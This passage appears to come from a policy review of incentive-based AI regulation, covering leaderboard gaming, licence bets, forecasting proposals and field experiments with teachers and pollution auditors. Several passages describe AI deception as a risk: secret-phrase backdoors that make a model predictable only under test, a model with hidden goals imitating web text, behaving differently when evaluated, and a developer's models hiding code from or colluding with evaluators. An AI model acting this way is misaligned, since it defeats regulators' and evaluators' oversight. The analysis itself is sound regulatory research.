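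3. The developer's outside gain from a higher or lower forecast is small compared with the penalty for inaccuracy. Under the Brier score, this means that b/(2k) is close to zero.
4. The developer can't cheaply change the outcome to match its forecast, whether by holding the model back or by tuning it for the test.
5. Publishing the forecast has little effect on the outcome.
6. Someone other than the developer measures the outcome accurately, whatever the government decides after reading the forecast.
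7. The government does not hand out extra resources according to the forecast or use good results to tighten later terms, and developers believe that it will keep to this.

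## Theoretical designs for AI developers

Researchers have designed several schemes specifically for AI developers. Some change the test or the payment so that developers no longer benefit from gaming the system. Others rely on forecasts, either from the developer or from an outsider who can see the developer's work. The support for these schemes so far consists of proofs, simulations, small experiments and argument.

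### Tuning every model before the test

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models a benchmark as a game. The benchmark's designer first chooses how to test the models, and each developer then decides how much to tune its model to the benchmark. A model's score depends on that tuning and on its underlying ability, which the designer can't see. The developer's reward depends only on its model's rank, and its profit is that reward minus the cost of the tuning.

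An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if no developer can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose developer A has a slightly better model than developer B, first place is worth $100 million and second place is worth nothing. If A does no tuning, B can overtake it by spending $1 million on tuning, so it does. A spends a little to retake the lead, B responds, and this continues until B would have to spend more than $100 million to lead. B is then better off doing no tuning, so A no longer needs to tune either. Once A stops, B can overtake it for $1 million again.

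Chen and colleagues prove that the only possible stable outcome is one in which nobody tunes, and that the ranking by score then matches the ranking by ability. It exists only if, for every rank $r$ below the first,

$$c(e_r) \ge R_{r-1} - R_r$$

Here $R_r$ is the reward for rank $r$, $e_r$ is the amount of tuning the model in that rank needs to overtake the one above it, and $c(e_r)$ is the cost of that tuning. The condition fails when models score so close together that a little tuning changes their order, as leading models often do. Scores can be this close on easy benchmarks, where every model is near the maximum, and on very hard ones, where they all do badly. The proof covers only developers that settle on a fixed amount of tuning. Developers might vary the amount at random, but that would make the ranking partly random too.

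A government that awards compute by rank controls at least part of what each rank is worth, whereas customers and investors decide what first place on an ordinary leaderboard is worth. If each rank earns only slightly more compute than the one below, a developer gains little extra compute by overtaking a rival, whatever its rank. With a single large grant for first place, the government rewards only reaching the top, and with equal grants for the top five, it rewards only finishing fifth or higher.

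The paper studies a repair called tune-before-test, which acts on the other side of the inequality by increasing the effort needed to overtake another model. The designer trains every submitted model on the same benchmark-specific data before scoring it. Tuning has diminishing returns, so once every model has had a lot of it, a developer's own extra tuning barely changes the score.

In a case study, Chen and colleagues tuned five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on Winogrande, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. They treated larger models as more able. With no shared tuning, one model could overtake another with 18 extra training steps. After 3,000 shared steps, overtaking would take at least 384,668 extra steps. The experiment ran for only 3,000 steps, so the larger number comes from extending fitted curves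 more than a hundred times beyond the data.

Even if the number is right, it may not deter anyone. Each step used 8 examples, so 384,668 steps would use about 3.1 million. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind of training cost about $0.0002 per example with a small model. At that price, the rival would pay roughly $600, assuming it could find enough useful examples. Leading models cost far more to train, but a licence or a national compute grant could be worth millions of times $600.

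Tune-before-test also needs suitable training data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) tuned one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. A tester's choice of data could therefore determine which model scores highest. Some benchmarks have no training data, and the data provided for MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, is mostly reading comprehension.

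Wang and Heckel propose a method that avoids the problem. The tester first trains the model on a single question with a known answer, so it learns the format. The model then answers the benchmark's questions repeatedly, and the tester rewards it for matching its own most common answer. The choice of starting question changed the result by less than 1%. After this treatment, most of the advantage that specially tuned mathematics models had over their untuned originals disappeared. One group of models, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept its lead, which suggests the method doesn't erase every difference.

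Both methods require the tester to train the model. A developer that keeps its model's inner workings secret would have to hand them over or carry out the training under supervision. The theory also assumes that developers want to rank high, so it offers no protection against a developer that wants a low score on a dangerous ability.

### Secret tests that change over time

Tune-before-test corrects for unequal preparation, but it can't reward abilities that the benchmark leaves out. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies an evaluator that knows only some of the tasks that matter to society and a developer that may know of others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer trains for that list. The paper proves that when the evaluator doesn't know every task that matters, no fixed, published test can guarantee that the developer will produce the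 model that is best for society.

One proposed remedy is to keep the list of evaluation tasks secret and score the model on a task drawn at random. Suppose the evaluator has tasks only in English, but society also needs the model to work in Swahili. A developer that can see the list will ignore Swahili, but if the list is secret, it may think there is a 30% chance of a Swahili task and train for one. The evaluator benefits because the developer overestimates the range of tasks the evaluator has.

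The guarantee depends on the developer's beliefs about the test. The loss to society is at most

$$4B \cdot TV$$

where $B$ is the largest possible gap between two models' scores on any task, and $TV$ measures how far the developer's beliefs are from society's priorities, on a scale from 0 to 1. If scores run from 0 to 1, no loss can exceed 1, so the guarantee is empty once $TV$ reaches 0.25. A developer that thinks the evaluator cares only about programming will train mostly for programming, whether or not the test is secret.

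A score from one random task is also very noisy. Using more tasks reduces the noise, but developers learn from every task they see. Suppose society cares about 400 tasks and the evaluator uses 8 per round. Even if the developer starts with exactly the right beliefs, the guarantee provides no assurance after 17 rounds, because by then the developer knows too much about what the evaluator tends to ask. With one task per round, the guarantee lasts 133 rounds.

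Truong and colleagues show that an evaluator can recover by continually finding and filling gaps in its test, for example by using the public's reports of failures. In their simulations, based on a multiple-choice benchmark, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never updated the test, but peaked and then fell if it did. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated the test slowly, which they say is how many benchmarks work by default.

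They also derive a rule of thumb for how many tasks to use. If there are 400 relevant tasks, the evaluator replaces a tenth of its test each round, and a model passes tasks about half the time, the rule gives 3 or 4 tasks per round. A score based on so few tasks has a standard error of about 27 percentage points. That error might be tolerable if a government spread small amounts of compute over many rounds, but it is far too large for deciding a licence. The government could use more tasks, but it would then have to replace them faster.

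Replacing tests is slow. HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year. Secrecy also conflicts with accountability. A developer that loses a licence because of a secret test will want to see the questions, and any questions it sees can no longer be used in the test.

### Weighting questions by the response they provoke

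Most benchmarks give every question equal weight. Haupt and colleagues use Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker with several tasks to ask what the weights should be, given that developers will respond to them. For a single question, the best weight is

$$v = w \cdot \frac{x}{x + rs}$$

Here $w$ is the value to society of better performance on the question, $x$ is how much a given expense improves performance, $s$ is the noise in the result, and $r$ is the developer's dislike of risk. If $x$ equals $rs$, the question gets half the weight that its value to society alone would justify. A question counts for less if training hardly improves the answer or if luck largely determines it. With many questions, the formula also accounts for training that improves several answers at once.

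Haupt and colleagues estimated these quantities for a standard collection of benchmarks. To measure value to society, they used a survey that asked 1,500 workers which parts of their jobs they would like AI to take over or help with. On that measure, every mathematics question scored lower than at least one general-knowledge question. Fine-tuning (further training on example answers) was the cheapest way to improve performance on half of the questions. The initial training on huge amounts of text, which costs much more, was the cheapest way for only 14%. Equal weights would therefore push developers towards whatever fine-tuning can improve quickly.

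The paper does not calculate a final set of weights. It acknowledges that workers' preferences leave out consumers, scientists and safety, and a ministry that wanted AI for scientific research might well give mathematics the most weight. The estimates also come from models far smaller than the leading ones.

A more basic problem for a government worried about gaming is that the model treats any rise in a score as a real improvement, whereas Chen and colleagues treat benchmark-specific tuning as pure waste. A question that developers can tune for with little effort has a large $x$, so the formula gives it more weight. To use the formula safely, a government would first have to measure how much of each improvement carries over to an audit test.

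### Licences as bets on test results

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) treats a licence as a bet that a developer places on its own test results. To enter the market, the developer pays a fee, $C$, and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence payoff, $\pi(z)$, is the most the developer may charge for its service if the test produces evidence $z$, and it cannot exceed a ceiling, $R$.

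The regulator decides which evidence distributions comply with its rules. An evidence distribution gives the probability of each possible test result for a particular model. The developer knows its model's distribution, while the regulator sees only a sample from it. The scheme has two aims:

- *Obedience.* A non-compliant developer can't expect to recover its fee, whichever licence it chooses. Its expected payoff is at most $C$.
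- *Feasibility.* Every compliant developer can find at least one licence with an expected payoff above $C$.

If both hold, compliant developers apply and non-compliant ones choose not to. Suppose a developer pays $15 million to apply for a licence that is worth $100 million if its model passes a test and nothing otherwise. A non-compliant developer with a 20% chance of passing by luck expects $20 million, which is more than the fee, so it applies. If the regulator makes the test stricter and cuts that chance to 10%, the developer expects only $10 million and doesn't apply. The chance of a lucky pass must be no more than $C/R$, which is 15% here. For a licence worth $10 billion and a test that wrongly passes 5% of non-compliant models, the fee would have to be at least $500 million.

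A licence can also gain or lose value with each test question. Suppose a model must refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests. The licence starts at the value of the fee, and the developer chooses how much of that value to stake on each question. With one possible stake, each refusal multiplies the value by 1.05 and each failure multiplies it by 0.55. If the model refuses exactly 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the developer expects only its fee back. At 95% the average is 1.025, and the expected value grows over many questions until it nears the ceiling. At 85% the average is 0.975, so the developer expects to lose money.

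#### Why checklists usually fail

Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme can deter every non-compliant developer and keep every compliant one if and only if the non-compliant evidence distributions form a closed convex set. The set is convex if any mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant. It is closed if it includes its boundary, so a model exactly at the limit counts as non-compliant.

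A checklist of separate pass marks usually breaks the convexity condition. Suppose a model must score above 70% on both a safety test and a fairness test. A developer with two models that each fail a different test could pass both by sending each request to one of the models at random.

| Service | Safety test | Fairness test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 95% | 55% | Fails on fairness |
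| Model H | 55% | 95% | Fails on safety |
| G or H at random | 75% | 75% | Passes both |

The mixture passes although neither model has improved. Its expected payoff from a licence is the average of G's and H's expected payoffs from the same licence. If the regulator has set the payoffs so that G's and H's expected payoffs are both below the fee, the mixture's is too, even though the mixture complies with the rules. A developer with a single model that scores 75% on both tests and produces the same evidence would also have to stay out. The regulator must therefore either let in some non-compliant developers or lose some compliant ones.

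Whether the mixture is cheating depends on the rule's purpose. If the regulator cares only about how often the service gives a safe or fair answer, the mixture isn't cheating, because the service scores 75% on both tests either way. If the regulator wants each model to be sound on its own, the mixture evades the rule.

One solution is to refuse a licence to any model whose scores a mixture of failing models could produce. In this example, a model would need an average above 85% across the two tests, so a model with 80% on both would meet the original rule but get no licence. Adding tests quickly widens the range of scores that meet the original rule but are refused. With ten such tests, a model with equal scores would need more than 97% on every one.

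The regulator could instead set one pass mark for a weighted average. This satisfies the theorem, but lets a high score on one test make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, a model that scores 100% on fairness and 55% on safety would average 77.5% and clear a pass mark of 76%. A regulator may find that unacceptable for dangerous abilities.

Singh and colleagues also ran the scheme on two image classifiers that had to tell land birds from water birds. One relied heavily on the background, because most of the water birds in the training photographs were on water. With a fee of 15 and a ceiling of 250, the better classifier's licence reached the ceiling, while the other's never recovered the fee.

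Regulators rarely control what a developer may charge. A fee of hundreds of millions of dollars would keep out small companies, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme could entrench large ones. The scheme also works only through expected profit, so a developer willing to lose money can still enter. Most importantly, the test must sample the behaviour users will get. Otherwise, a developer whose model behaves differently under test can win the bet with a non-compliant model.

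### Predicting the model's own outputs

A language model writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Turner (2023), in *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, proposed that developers be required to predict these probabilities before releasing a powerful model. A government would supply perhaps a few hundred new prompts. The developer would predict the model's probabilities without running the model or using any other AI that the developer couldn't predict equally well. The developer would pass if its average error was within a fixed tolerance.

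Turner reasoned that such detailed predictions probably require a real understanding of how the model works. Developers would then have a commercial reason to pay for research into understanding their models, and to build models that are easier to predict. Building more predictable models is a way of influencing the outcome being forecast, which weakens ordinary forecast scores, but Turner counted it as a benefit here.

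The most obvious objection is that nobody could pass the test. Turner thought that passing would probably take a serious effort even for a tiny model with 6.3 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A looser tolerance would make the test passable but easier to game. One commenter suggested training the model to match simple statistics about which word tends to follow which, closely enough that a table of those statistics would pass. Turner replied that this would badly damage the model's performance.

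A more serious objection is that a model might be predictable only during tests. A developer could train its model to behave stupidly unless a prompt begins with a secret phrase. The government wouldn't know the phrase, so the developer would need to predict only the stupid version's behaviour. The commenter who suggested this compared it to Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests, and Turner accepted that it was a concern.

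The model itself could cause the same problem. Another commenter imagined a very capable AI with hidden goals that imitates ordinary web text because this serves those goals. Developers could predict its output well by predicting web text, until the AI detected an opportunity to act differently. Turner suggested also asking developers to predict how the model would behave after someone altered its internal workings, which would require more than knowledge of web text.

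Passing the test also wouldn't show that a model is safe, because a developer could correctly predict that its model will do harm. In June 2023 Turner stopped presenting the test as sufficient for release and recommended it as one evaluation among several. In March 2024 Turner withdrew the proposal for a reason separate from most of these objections. Turner no longer believed in "deceptive alignment", the idea that a model would behave well during training to conceal other goals.

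### Reporting expected capabilities before training

Predicting a test score is much easier than predicting individual probabilities. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) called on developers to study weaker models and try to forecast the evaluation results of a planned training run. *Certified Safe* (2024) went further with "checkpoint capability estimation", in which developers estimate a model's abilities at several stages of training and the estimates are compared with measured results. A large gap would be a warning that the developer did not understand the model.

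Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests that developers report the expected capability level together with the expected compute, training time and data. Capability should be roughly in proportion to the other quantities, because more compute and data tend to produce a more capable model. A developer that reports an enormous training run but a modest model would face questions. The government can therefore check the forecast before any results exist, which it can't do with a forecast score.

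Developers may object that the reports would reveal their costs and release dates to competitors. Belfield proposes sharing sensitive details only with trusted bodies such as the home government. He also argues that the burden would be small, because companies planning such an expensive project already have the information.

None of these proposals sets out a payment for accuracy, so the incentives would depend on what a government did with the reports. Developers would have a reason to estimate high if exceeding an estimate led to an investigation, and to estimate low if approaching a risk threshold led to one. A developer could also stop training once the model reached the reported level, then improve it by other means. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points out that some improvements come from outside the usual training process and cost very little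 by comparison. Even an honest estimate made before training could therefore be far too low by the time people use the model.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) lists what else must be true before such forecasts can support regulation. The early abilities that evaluators look for must appear long enough before the dangerous ones for the warning to arrive in time. Evaluators must also bring out the model's full ability and track everything that will change between today's models and the next ones. According to the paper, there are no good methods for establishing that certain abilities will appear before others.

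Since then, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) has reported some success with a simple case, forecasting when language models would develop induction heads, internal components that help a model continue a repeated pattern. The forecasts came with calibrated margins of error, and there were no false alarms in 18 training runs in which the ability could not appear. Zero out of 18 is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 15%. Forecasting a well-understood component is also very different from forecasting whether a model will be able to plan a cyberattack.

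### Outside forecasters with inside access

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that a government agency or its contractor, instead of developers, produce the forecasts using a set of AI evaluators. The evaluators would have read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each would separately estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming the developer's current or planned work continued.

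The questions would have to be precise enough that a bet on the answer could be settled. One example is a question about the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029, if OpenAI releases a future model called GPT-7 by June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. The incident would count only if access to that model was a substantial cause.

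A fixed rule would combine the forecasts into one figure, for example by taking the highest. If that figure rose above a threshold, regulators would intervene, most naturally by pausing further development while human auditors investigated. Development could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed low for a set period. Abaluck does not set the threshold, but says a more than 10% risk of extinction within a year would require immediate action.

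Nobody can check the evaluators against a record of past AI disasters, so the proposal scores them on forecasts of smaller, more frequent events. These include model release dates, benchmark results for unreleased models, minor security incidents and success at persuading people to do things. The evaluators would have to show that their inside access lets them beat skilled human forecasters on these questions. Abaluck found that by mid-2026 the best language models forecast about as well as the median member of the public in a forecasting study, but worse than people with a proven record. He recommends using expert human forecasts alongside the models' until the models catch up.

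Accurate forecasts of common events are only limited evidence that an evaluator can forecast rare ones. An evaluator might be excellent at predicting benchmark results and still confuse a 1% risk of disaster with a 2% risk. It would take roughly 800 comparable forecasts to distinguish those two risks using outcomes alone. And if a forecast triggers a pause, no one can check what would have happened otherwise, just as the manager can't check the forecast for the software developer they didn't hire.

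Since developers no longer make the forecasts, they can't skew them to please investors or regulators. But evaluators see only what developers show them, and a developer that fears a pause has a strong incentive to hide worrying results. Abaluck proposes regular audits to check that the evaluators have the full record. Deliberate concealment would bring heavy fines, loss of permission to train or release models, and criminal charges. If a pause would cost a developer $1 billion and auditors have a 20% chance of discovering the concealment, the penalty must cost the developer the equivalent of at least $5 billion to deter it.

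Even complete records may not capture everything relevant. Staff who know that an evaluator reads their research notes can discuss their worries in person, or avoid running an experiment whose result might trigger a pause. An audit can detect a deleted file much more easily than a decision not to run an experiment. The developer's own AI models might also hide code from the evaluators or collude with them. Abaluck would use several evaluators of different origins and keep their identities secret from developers, but he doubts that anyone can entirely prevent models from hiding code.

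## Experiments with forecasters, teachers and auditors

Schemes that pay for accuracy or results work only if people respond to the payments as the theory predicts. Randomised experiments can test this by giving similar people different payment rules and comparing what they do. The most relevant experiments involve students who state probabilities, teachers who earn bonuses for exam results, and firms that audit factories.

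### Forecasters who already know the answer

A payment rule that rewards honesty in theory can still produce dishonest reports if people misunderstand or dislike the rewards. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the lottery version of the Brier score, under which even risk-averse forecasters should do best by reporting honestly.

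The participants were undergraduates in a laboratory in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a computer chose between a red urn and a blue one, and the student saw the probability that it had chosen red (say 80%) and then had to state that probability. A student who understood the task and wanted the $8 prize only had to repeat the number, and any other answer counted as false. All the students were told that honest answers gave the best chance of winning, but what else they learned about the payments depended on which group of about 60 they were in.

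| What students learned, besides that honesty was best | False reports | False reports when the true probability wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 22% | 20% |
| A short verbal description of the payment rule | 25% | 28% |
| Exact chances of winning, with a calculator to combine them | 33% | 40% |
| Exact chances of winning | 42% | 53% |

Showing students the exact incentives nearly doubled the rate of false reports. When the true probability wasn't 50%, more than half of the false reports lay between the truth and 50%. A fifth group saw their chances of winning only after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 22% at the start to 34% by the last two rounds, as they learned how the payments worked.

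The payments may explain why. If the true probability of red is 80%, an honest student has a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes those chances to 91% and 51%. This lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, a loss of 8 cents on an $8 prize, but it looks like a good trade because the student gives up 5 percentage points in the likely case and gains 15 in the unlikely one.

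The calculator showed students this overall chance, but it removed only some of the false reports. Danz and colleagues attribute roughly a quarter of these reports to difficulty in combining the two chances, 38% to the task itself, and 37% to some other effect of the incentives, such as a wish to hedge. Students who disliked risk were no more likely to give false reports. Danz and colleagues also offered 162 people the same lotteries without mentioning forecasts, and most did not choose the one with the best overall chance. Explaining the payments also increased false reports under an ordinary Brier-type score, from 26% to 39%.

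This kind of shading can hide real differences between forecasters. In another experiment, men and women estimated their chances of winning an arithmetic contest. Among people who had performed equally well, men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than women's when participants didn't see the payment details, and 4 points higher when they did, a gap small enough to be due to chance. A regulator comparing a confident developer with an unsure one could lose information in the same way.

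Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre (*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*). Because they used the same data, their result doesn't show whether other people would behave the same way. In a separate online experiment, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several payment rules with asking people for their beliefs without paying for accuracy. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* reports that the rules' theoretical advantages did not always produce better data.

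A government could try to keep its payment rule vague, but developers would have a strong incentive to work it out. Danz and colleagues are also uneasy about this approach because it relies on forecasters not understanding their incentives. They suggest asking less precise questions and making the rewards differ more between answers. A regulator that only needs to know whether a probability is above 30% can ask that and penalise a wrong answer more heavily.

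A company with statisticians would probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes than these students. But it would lose just as little by telling small lies and, unlike the students, would have outside reasons to tell them. Paying for forecasts can also change the behaviour being forecast. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) describes an experiment by Rutström and Wilcox in which paying players for their predictions changed how they played a repeated game. The players may have changed their play because the payments made them think differently about the game, rather than because they gained from playing differently.

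### Prizes for Kenyan teachers

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied a prize scheme that a Dutch charity ran for two years in western Kenya. Fifty of 100 primary schools were chosen at random to take part. Teachers at the schools with the highest or most improved average marks in district exams won goods worth 21% to 43% of a typical month's salary, ranging from $26 bed linen to a $51 suit. Teachers at 24 of the 50 schools won prizes.

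The charity anticipated that schools might keep weak pupils away from the exam, so it counted absent pupils as scoring 0 in English and 15 out of 100 in the other subjects, where guessing would earn about 25. By the second year, schools in the scheme scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than the others on the prize formula.

About two-thirds of that gain came from getting more pupils to sit the exam. Participation rose by 7 percentage points, although the dropout rate did not fall. Persuading an absent pupil to attend raised that pupil's average mark in the formula from about 13 to a typical 38, or roughly two standard deviations. Few teachers could raise a mark that much by teaching, so the rule that prevented one kind of gaming had created an easier way to raise the score.

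Marks on the exam rose by about 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers also ran an audit test, where the effect in the second year was close to zero. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the two effects differed. But pupils in the scheme also improved more on multiple-choice questions, which the district exams used, than on fill-in-the-blank questions, which made up most of the second-year audit test. This suggests they had learned exam technique. A year after the prizes ended, the lead on the prize formula had almost disappeared.

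Teachers in the scheme were absent as often as other teachers, about 20% of the time, and set no more homework, but headmasters reported more exam preparation sessions. An earlier version of *Teacher Incentives* adds that teaching methods did not change. When asked, 75% of teachers said they had set more homework because of the scheme, but pupils' accounts showed no difference between the two groups of schools.

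### Bonuses for Indian teachers

A trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had much better results. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) randomly assigned 100 schools to bonuses based on the results of each teacher's own pupils, 100 to bonuses based on the whole school's results, and 100 to no bonus. Teachers received 500 rupees (about $11) for each percentage point of improvement in average mathematics and language marks, excluding the first five points in the first year. The average bonus was about 3% of a year's salary (a little over a third of a month's pay), which was similar to the stakes in Kenya.

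The design made gaming difficult. Every pupil's progress affected the average, so teachers gained nothing by concentrating on pupils near a pass mark. In the first year, a pupil who missed the final test counted as having made no progress, and in the second year as having fallen five points. Outside teams ran the tests, checked pupils' identities and marked the papers centrally. Pupils had seen very few of the questions before.

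After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They also did better in science and social studies, which earned no bonus. The 2009 version of *Teacher Performance Pay* reports gains both on textbook-style questions and on questions that tested familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Teachers did not attend more often. Muralidharan and Sundararaman conclude that the teachers put more effort into teaching when present, but their evidence comes from interviews with the teachers. Classroom observers found no significant difference in teaching activity.

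Individual bonuses raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations and school-wide bonuses by 0.15, although the evidence that the two differ is fairly weak. Other schools in the same project received an extra teacher or a cash grant for materials instead. Their scores rose less than half as much as those in the bonus schools, even though the extra resources cost more than the bonuses.

Muralidharan (2011), in *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay*, followed the project for five years. Pupils who spent all of primary school under individual bonuses finished 0.54 standard deviations ahead in mathematics and 0.35 in language. The benefit lasted as long as the bonuses did, but these figures can't show whether it would continue after the bonuses ended. The Kenyan gains apparently did not. Muralidharan and Sundararaman point out that the effects of almost all education programmes fade after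 the programmes end, so fading alone doesn't prove that pupils had learned only exam technique.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman argue that bonuses work best where teachers initially make little effort and where preparing for exams resembles good teaching. Low effort can't explain why bonuses worked better in India than in Kenya, because teacher absence was high in both places. The difference probably arose because the Indian tests were harder to coach for and teachers could gain little by changing which students took them, but two trials in different countries aren't enough to establish this.

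The same payments may have no effect elsewhere. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite two American experiments, one by Goodman and Turner in New York and one by Springer and colleagues in Tennessee, in which performance pay had no effect on what pupils learned. Paying for scores has produced broad learning in some experiments, mostly narrow gains in others, and no gains in others.

### Ranking pupils against matched peers

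The Indian bonus depended on pupils' marks, so an easier test could raise teachers' pay even if pupils learned nothing extra. If easier questions added four points to every class's average, each teacher would earn another 2,000 rupees. Examiners can keep the difficulty constant by reusing old questions, but teachers can then drill pupils on them.

The economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal proposed pay-for-percentile, a bonus rule that avoids this problem by using only the order of pupils' marks. At the start of the year, officials match each pupil with pupils at other schools who have similar past results. At the end of the year, the pupils all take a new test. The teacher's score for each pupil is the percentage of matched peers whom that pupil beats, and the bonus depends on the average of these scores across the class.

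Suppose a pupil who began the year with 40 marks finishes ahead of 13 of 20 matched peers, so the teacher scores 65% for that pupil. If the new test is harder and everyone loses 10 marks, the pupil still beats 13 peers and the teacher's score doesn't change. This means examiners can write a completely new test each year without working out how its marks compare with last year's. Weak and strong pupils also count equally, because each competes only with pupils who started at a similar level.

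Teachers might find this harder to understand than a fixed payment per mark. Muralidharan and Sundararaman considered a contest with fixed prizes for their trial but chose a formula based on each school's results, partly because it was more transparent. *Pay by Design*, which reports an experiment comparing ways of turning pupils' results into pay, found little earlier evidence on whether schemes that are attractive in theory work better in practice than simpler ones.

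The main difficulty with AI models would be finding enough matched peers. With only five comparable developers, overtaking one more rival would raise a developer's score by 25 percentage points, which could again encourage developers to tune models for the test. New questions would stop developers from training on the old ones, but not from training for the format. If every developer did so equally, the ranking would stay the same and wouldn't show that test results were inflated. A rank also can't show whether a model is safe enough for a licence, since the best of five dangerous models would still come first.

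### Auditors who no longer depend on the factory

Teachers in these trials had no role in marking the rewarded exams. In the Indian state of Gujarat, by contrast, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, to change this. It covered 473 industrial plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, about half of which were randomly assigned to the new system.

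Under the old system, an auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution and sent a report to the regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, much less than a full set of measurements should have cost. Some auditors were evidently reporting readings they had not taken. The experiment changed four parts of this system.

1. *Assignment.* The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could no longer shop for a lenient one.
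2. *Central payment.* Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. *Back-checks.* Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. *Accuracy pay.* In the second year, the half of auditors whose reports best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

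The researchers also ordered back-checks at plants that had stayed under the old system, to measure false reporting there. Auditors had reported soot and dust levels between 75% and 100% of the legal limit at 73% of these plants. The back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit, while the audit reports had put 7% over it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

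The new system cut these false readings by about 80% and removed about 70% of the average gap between reported and actual pollution. Some false reporting remained. For soot and dust, auditors under the new system still reported 39% of plants as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Pollution itself fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because plants released cleaner water. This average partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and limiting the influence of extreme readings reduces the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which fits the idea that honest reports changed behaviour where plants expected serious consequences. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power or water in fewer than 10% of cases just above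 the limit, but in more than 70% of cases over ten times the limit.

#### Which change deserves the credit

The experiment tested all the changes together, so random assignment can't show how much each contributed. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new one. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors, or that auditors became more honest because they had more money.

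The evidence for a separate effect is strongest for accuracy pay, because it began a year after the other changes. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, after allowing for existing trends, with no similar jump elsewhere. That suggests the bonus made reports more accurate, as long as nothing else changed at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks helped too. Auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system if one of their clients had recently been back-checked, possibly because they now expected checks there too.

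No comparable evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts work together. Without checks, auditors could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would still win business. This reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't show that a government could drop one part and keep most of the benefit.

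In a similar system for AI, a public body would assign evaluators to developers, pay the evaluators from a common fund and have another team repeat some evaluations under the same conditions. In the Gujarat scheme, plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run cleaner that day. AI evaluation would share this weakness, because a model that behaves differently when tested could mislead both the evaluator and the team that repeats the work.

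### Small stakes and short trials

Of these experiments, the Gujarat trial is the closest to AI regulation, because it involved companies with something to hide and a regulator that could punish them. It shows that making auditors independent and checking their work can greatly reduce false reports. The teaching trials show that paying for scores can improve what the tests are meant to measure, but the effect depends on details such as who takes the test.

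The students were competing for $8, and the highest and lowest accuracy pay in Gujarat differed by about $350 per audit. These effects would not simply scale up with the much higher stakes in the AI industry. If a licence is worth $1 billion to a developer, an evaluator's $1 million accuracy bonus is small compared with what the developer could afford to offer for a favourable report, including a well-paid job later. A developer could still make such an offer if random assignment kept it from choosing its evaluator.

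Short trials also give people little time to learn how to exploit a scheme. In Kenya, the gain on the prize formula grew from 0.13 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 in the second, as teachers learned the rules. Students in the Pittsburgh laboratory began shading their answers within a few rounds of seeing their payments. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors, which a two-year trial could easily miss. AI developers can retest their models every week, so they would probably learn to exploit a scheme faster than schools do.

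The participants also had little power over the rules. The Gujarat plants were small or medium-sized, with less than about $2 million in capital each. Even so, the state's industry had gone to court to end the audit requirement, and lost. A large AI developer could spend far more on lawyers and lobbying to change how a government scores its models.

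## Evidence from schools and colleges funded by results

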